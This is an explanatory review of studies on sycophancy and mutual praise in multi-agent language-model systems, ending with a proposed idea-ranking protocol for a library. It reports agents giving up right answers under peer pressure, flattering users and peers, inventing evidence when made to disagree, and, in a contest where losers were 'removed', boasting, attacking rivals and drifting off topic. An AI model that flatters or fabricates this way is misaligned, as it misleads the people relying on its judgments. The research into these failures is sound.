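In an earlier test, a model reviewer was probably no better than a typical human reviewer, and the human reviewers agreed very little with each other. For 500 conference papers, *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.18 between the model's score and the average human score, and only 0.14 between two human reviewers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an average is less noisy than a single score. If two reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others.

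Using a panel of models may not add much independent judgment. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The points raised by pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. Two reviewers may both notice a real fault, so overlap doesn't by itself show shared error. But if models also tend to miss the same faults, averaging their scores will help less than the number of reviewers suggests.

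### Ratings before and after the work was done

The best check on a praised idea is to carry it out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Human experts had rated the ideas before the work began, and expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects.

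| Score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas led on every measure at first but trailed at the end. This resembles uneven inflation, in which one group of ideas gets extra points that place it above better ideas. The reversal is uncertain because the final differences weren't statistically significant when each idea counted once, but the AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more on all four measures.

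Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed the method would work. They also missed problems, such as high computing costs and weak comparisons with earlier methods, that became clear once someone ran the experiments. Some AI ideas impressed reviewers partly because they were impractical. One reviewer was excited by a plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead to save time and money. In all, researchers replaced human evaluations in six AI ideas and in no human ideas. Excluding those six barely changed the results.

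The early ratings also failed to identify the best ideas within each group. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so the early ratings may have been somewhat informative. But the result casts doubt on the compression calculation, which assumed that frank ratings pick the better idea 92% of the time. If even experts' frank ratings are a poor guide, praise reduces accuracy by less, and removing it would improve choices less than the calculation suggests.

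Si and colleagues used human raters and didn't measure praise. The ideas were limited to ways of prompting language models, and the model that wrote them is now several generations old. Carrying out an idea is also an imperfect test of it, because the result depends partly on the skill of whoever does the work, as *IdeaScientist* points out.

Si's team then automated the test. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes systems that carry out ideas for training language models and use the results to guide the search for new ones. The guided search beat the methods they compared it with. But when they used the results as a reward for training the model that proposes ideas, the range of its ideas could collapse. Real results can therefore expose an overrated idea without stopping a model from proposing the same kind of idea repeatedly.

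## What reduces mutual praise, and what does it cost?

The two remedies with large measured effects are letting an agent hear one well-argued objection and not telling it that everyone else agrees. But researchers have tested remedies mainly on exam questions, by counting how often agents give up a right answer or accept a wrong one. Only one of the studies below measured flattery, and it did so in a contest between agents. So we can mostly only guess how well any remedy would work on mutual praise.

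### Telling agents not to give in

The cheapest remedy is an instruction, such as the more aggressive prompting that seems to have ended the all-night rambling in Project Vend.

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested instructions more carefully. The test used humanities questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and confidently on its own. When shown answers from three other models, all arguing for the same wrong option, Llama gave up its right answer 75.75% of the time. The best of five defensive instructions cut this rate by 65 percentage points against the kind of pressure it was written for, but by only 14 to 28 points against other kinds. An instruction to resist a majority might therefore do little against compliments, though the study didn't test them.

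An instruction takes almost no compute, but Shapira and colleagues found that it can make a model less responsive to sources other than the user.

### Telling agents how sycophantic their peers are

In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about how sycophantic their peers were. Their groups contained six open models: Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. A user claimed that a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question was right, and each agent replied "correct" or "incorrect". The agents answered alone first, then read one another's replies and could change their own over several rounds. In some discussions they also saw a label for each peer, ranging from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

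To produce the labels, the researchers compared each model's private and public answers. They got the private answer by asking the question neutrally, and the public answer by asking again with the user's claim included. Suppose a model's private answers contradict the user's claims on 80 of 100 questions, but its public answer is still "correct" on 20 of those 80. Its stance-change sycophancy is 20/80, or 25%. If its public answer is also "correct" on 15 of the other 20 questions, its agreement rate is 35/100, or 35%. A third measure, confident sycophancy, is the average probability the model gives to "correct" on the same 80 questions, so a low-probability "correct" counts for less than a high-probability one.

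Kasprova and colleagues applied these measures at three points. The base score comes from the answers the model gives alone. The discussion-based score comes from its final answers in a practice discussion. The dynamic score starts at the base score and rises by 0.2 each time the model switches to the user's side during practice.

Labels from the simplest score, the base score, worked best, raising the accuracy of the group's majority by 10.5 percentage points. The smallest Llama gained 22 points, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen showed no statistically significant change. The same labels raised accuracy by 14 points on 15 new subjects. On a conference poster, Kasprova and colleagues also report that the group's sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8%, which appears to mean percentage points.

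However, the user was wrong every time, so an agent that always replied "incorrect" would have scored perfectly. The labels also came with a note that a more sycophantic agent had been more likely to "validate the user's incorrect stance", which suggests that the user tends to be wrong. Agents in the unlabelled discussions got no such hint. Random labels also generally reduced sycophancy, but by less than the real ones, so some of the gain probably came from the hint and some from the labels' information about particular peers. A fairer test would make the user right half the time.

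The researchers say the labels moved influence from the small Llamas to more reliable Qwen models. They counted one model as influencing another when the second switched to an answer the first had just given. The larger Llama's share of the influence over its peers fell for all five, but the smaller Llama's fell for only two.

The study measured agreement with a user, not praise between agents. A developer could adapt it by showing each agent ten plainly bad proposals, counting how many it praises, and including that count in the other agents' prompts. If agent A knew that agent B had called nine of the ten brilliant, it would have reason to ignore B's next "brilliant". This requires only a short test and a few lines of prompt, but it could also lead A to dismiss B's praise when it was deserved.

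### Rewriting the task during the discussion

*CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) describes a system that interrupts a debate when most agents keep repeating their answers, when most agents swap answers with each other, or when agents adopt a peer's answer with nearly the same explanation. A specially trained copy of GPT-4o then rewrites the question, usually expanding it from about 30 words to about 100, and the agents try again.

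Three GPT agents using the system scored 74% on finding books that met several conditions, compared with 60% for an ordinary debate with a judge. On questions about family relationships, they scored 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary debate. Gains on three other tests were smaller, and accuracy on trivia fell from 60% to 55%.

Pitre and colleagues measured sycophancy as copying or swapping answers without independent reasoning, and report that it fell by 7–30%. They acknowledge that part of the fall may come from shorter debates, which give agents fewer chances to copy.

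Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from clearer questions. One original question was how Johanna and Henry are related, given a story about family outings. The rewritten version included the facts that Wayne is Johanna's husband and Henry is Wayne's father, so the agents had only one easy step left. In a team of different models, removing the rewriting lowered accuracy by 6 to 34 points. But during testing the rewriting model received only the original question, not the agents' discussion, so it couldn't respond to anything they had said.

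Yao and colleagues object that the system treats sycophancy as purely bad and neglects the benefits of some agreeableness.

Training the rewriting model cost under $2 per test, but the training required example questions with known answers, and a library has no such collection of plans. Pitre and colleagues warn that the method may not suit creative tasks or problems with several good solutions. The interruption might suit these better than the rewriting. A program could pause a brainstorm after three consecutive messages with approval but no objection, then ask the agents when local teenagers are free. Nobody appears to have tested this.

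### Separate drafts, fewer links and blind scoring

Agents that write their first drafts separately can't copy the tone or content of each other's messages. But two copies of one model still share tastes, so both may propose a homework club. In the tests described earlier, separate drafting had mixed effects on the range of ideas, though working alone usually matched or beat debate in *The Cost of Consensus*. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) argue for a compromise in which agents share information but decide separately. They say this preserves some diversity and can work better when conditions keep changing.

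Separate drafts require extra calls to the model, and someone has to merge the duplicates. Agents also can't build on each other's first thoughts.

In sparse communication, each agent reads only some of the others. If six agents sit in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, there are 12 readings per round instead of 30. This takes less compute and slows the spread of praise, but an idea can still reach every agent within three rounds.

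Showing each agent fewer peers could also backfire. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that when four peers' arguments arrived in a user message, Llama 3.1 8B rarely gave up a right answer unless all four opposed it. An agent with fewer peers will see a unanimous mistake more often. If each peer is independently wrong 40% of the time, two peers are both wrong 16% of the time, and five are all wrong about 1% of the time.

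Blind scoring hides who wrote or supported a proposal, which should remove deference to a particular agent or to the group. Hiding the group's agreement may matter most, as Kumarappan and Mujoo found when they presented the same three wrong arguments in different ways.

| Presentation of the three arguments | Right answers given up |
|---|---|
| Model names and a closing line saying all three agree | 75.75% |
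| No names, but the closing line | 81.00% |
| No names and no closing line | 35.75% |

Hiding the names didn't help, but deleting one sentence about consensus cut the rate by 45 points. *When Identity Skews Debate* did find that hiding identities helped, and it also found that agents deferred to peers far more often than they favoured their own answers. Both results could hold if recognising its own answer affects an agent more than knowing which model wrote the others.

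Llama also gave up fewer of its right answers when the named peers' arguments came in a user message (75.75%) than when they appeared as its own earlier replies (97.75%) or as the output of a tool (98%). Developers can therefore avoid some of the pressure just by putting peers' arguments in a user message, at least with this small model.

All of these figures concern changed answers. The equivalent for brainstorming would be to delete sentences such as "we all love this plan" before anyone scores the plan. But scorers may then lose useful information, such as which agent had read a survey of local teenagers.

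### Critics that find faults and critics that invent them

The largest effect came from a single objector. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that when one peer argued for the right answer, the rate at which Llama gave in fell by 54 to 73 percentage points, wherever in the prompt the arguments appeared. But the researchers knew the right answer and had this peer defend it, whereas an agent assigned to criticise a library plan isn't given a right answer to defend.

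Critics are more likely to invent faults when their role requires them to disagree. In error-detection experiments by Chen, Niu and colleagues, agents that had to argue opposite sides made up evidence. Invented faults can also be persuasive. Kumarappan and Mujoo had the three peers give deliberately weak, almost nonsensical reasons, and Llama still abandoned 30.25% of its right answers when the reasons came in a user message and 93% when they appeared as its own earlier replies.

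A calculation with invented numbers shows why a critic should be allowed to report no serious fault. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals have a serious fault. A critic that must call every proposal seriously flawed will be right at most 30% of the time. Suppose a second critic is allowed to write "no serious fault found", and it catches 24 of the 30 faulty proposals and wrongly objects to 7 of the 70 sound ones. Then 24 of its 31 objections, or 77%, are right. It misses six faulty proposals, but other agents have a reason to take its objections seriously.

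Criticism is also more useful when someone can check it. "The plan lacks vision" could be said of any proposal, but a librarian can test the claim that "many teenagers play sport on Saturdays" by looking at local clubs' timetables.

### Mixing models

A critic built on a different model might notice faults that copies of the first model miss. Chen and Tong's team found that mixed groups of student agents produced more varied proposals, and the mixed team in *CONSENSAGENT* scored 80% on the book test, compared with 74% for GPT agents alone. But a mixed team takes more work to set up, and a weaker member can persuade a stronger one to abandon a correct answer.

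Mixing models doesn't always widen the range of ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three agents talk for at least 200 rounds with no set topic. The agents kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to the start of the conversation. The researchers tried 13 kinds of remedy, including mixed models, distinct personas, explicit requests for diversity and random interruptions. None reliably widened the range of coherent conversation.

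A single model continuing its own text settled in a similar way, so the narrowing doesn't require a partner or praise. Most versions had only three runs per model, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. The agents also had no problem to solve, and a real task with outside information might keep them from settling.

### Making agents compete

If agents are too friendly, a developer might set them against each other. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. A model judge scored their messages for flattery, boasting, alarmist language and attacks on rivals, and these scores together made up an over-competition score.

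On persuasive essays, this score rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18 in the contest. The share of debates that drifted off topic rose from 14.7% to 80.7%. The quality of the work fell on all three tasks.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Contest | Contest with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult searches | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions | Factual support | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
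| Persuasive essays | Factual support | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The fair judge commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and novelty after every round. This reduced the boasting and attacks and recovered some of the lost quality on the two open-ended tasks, but accuracy on the searches halved. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need.

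The agents showed little flattery in the ordinary debate, so the contest could do little to reduce it. Flattery rose sharply when the judge favoured particular agents regardless of their work. Competition for a judge's approval can therefore produce flattery as well as hostility.

The friendliness also returned after the contest. In a questionnaire, the researchers told each model that it had lost and asked about its rivals. All four models chose praise over criticism more than 90% of the time. Pressure to win seems to have temporarily suppressed their usual friendliness while greatly reducing their accuracy.

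### Changing the models

Training can reduce agreement with users, sometimes by a lot, as the Llama update did in Pandey's study. Research on training often defines the problem in terms of users, as Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) do in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*. Shapira and colleagues found that models which resist users also tend to resist other sources, which gives some reason to expect the benefits to carry over to agents.

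Kumarappan and Mujoo measured how training affects a model's agreement with other models, which few studies have done. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. In 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, the base models gave in to wrong peers at least as often as the further-trained versions. The later training, which includes preference training, therefore seems to have slightly reduced this kind of conformity. It may still have increased praise, which the study didn't measure.

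The same researchers recorded Llama's internal activity as it processed a question without the peers' arguments, then copied that activity into a run that included them. Copying it into the middle or later layers restored 96% of the probability that the right answer had lost. This helps locate where peer pressure affects the model, but it isn't a practical remedy, because a developer who can run the model without its peers can use the answer from that run.

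*Recovering Agentic Sovereignty* (2026) proposes changing how a model chooses its words, by penalising those that echo a harmful consensus while leaving the rest of the model's reasoning alone. The method needs no retraining. The paper's tests measure accuracy and how often agents blindly follow the group.

Making a model less sycophantic may not give it more ideas. Kong and colleagues altered a small Llama model's internal activity so that its bias towards compliance fell by 58%, but its conversations stayed just as narrow. They also trained a Qwen model to produce more diverse text. Its conversations then differed more from one another, but largely because each had broken down into its own repetitive nonsense. A developer who rewards a model for scoring high on diversity therefore needs to read its output too.

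### A protocol for the library

The library's two agents could start again with a procedure that gives them fewer opportunities to praise each other. No study has tested the whole procedure, and some of its steps are based only on inference from the evidence.

**Independent proposals.** A and B each write three proposals in separate sessions. Suppose four of the six are homework clubs. Merging the duplicates leaves the library with three ideas: a homework club, a recording studio and late opening before exams.

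One way to reduce mutual praise is to require written objections before any approval. A fresh copy of one of the agents reads each idea without knowing who wrote it. It lists up to three serious faults, with a way to check each one, or writes that it found none. For the teenagers' Saturday club, it asks whether they are free that day and suggests checking sports timetables. A librarian does so, finds that most matches are on Saturdays, and moves the club to Wednesday.

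An agent revises each plan to use **at most three components**. The homework club becomes a weekly session with free snacks and a booking app, without the points, the sponsors or the gold tier.

In a **removal round**, another agent goes through each plan and says what would fail without each component. For example, teenagers can turn up without booking, so the agent removes the app. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, cutting the plan from three components to two raises its chance of success from 73% to 81%. The agent should keep any component that serves as a backup.

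In **blind ranking**, a librarian or a different model ranks the three plans. The plans are in plain prose of similar length, with no names, compliments or claims that everyone agrees. Ranking prevents the judge from calling all three excellent. A model should rank the plans twice, seeing them in the opposite order the second time, to check that the order makes no difference.

| Step | Evidence | Inference |
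|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | Mixed results on the range of ideas | They prevent early praise from fixing the group on one plan |
| Objections before approval | Critique reduced duplicate ideas, and a correct objector protected right answers | Delaying approval makes agents look harder for faults |
| Limit on components | No direct test | The whole step |
| Removal round | People and models often prefer adding to removing, but no direct test | An explicit request to remove parts corrects this |
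| Blind ranking | Hiding consensus protected right answers on exam questions | It also improves choices among ideas |

The procedure takes 18 model calls if a model also does the merging and ranking: six for proposals, one for merging, three each for objections, revisions and removals, and two for ranking. The original conversation took six calls. Token use may not triple, since most calls don't include a growing transcript, but the procedure also takes up some of the librarian's time.

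If the librarian has little time, they should probably use it to check objections rather than rank plans, because both models and experts have struggled to judge untried ideas. Checking the sports timetable, for example, gives the group a fact that neither agent had.
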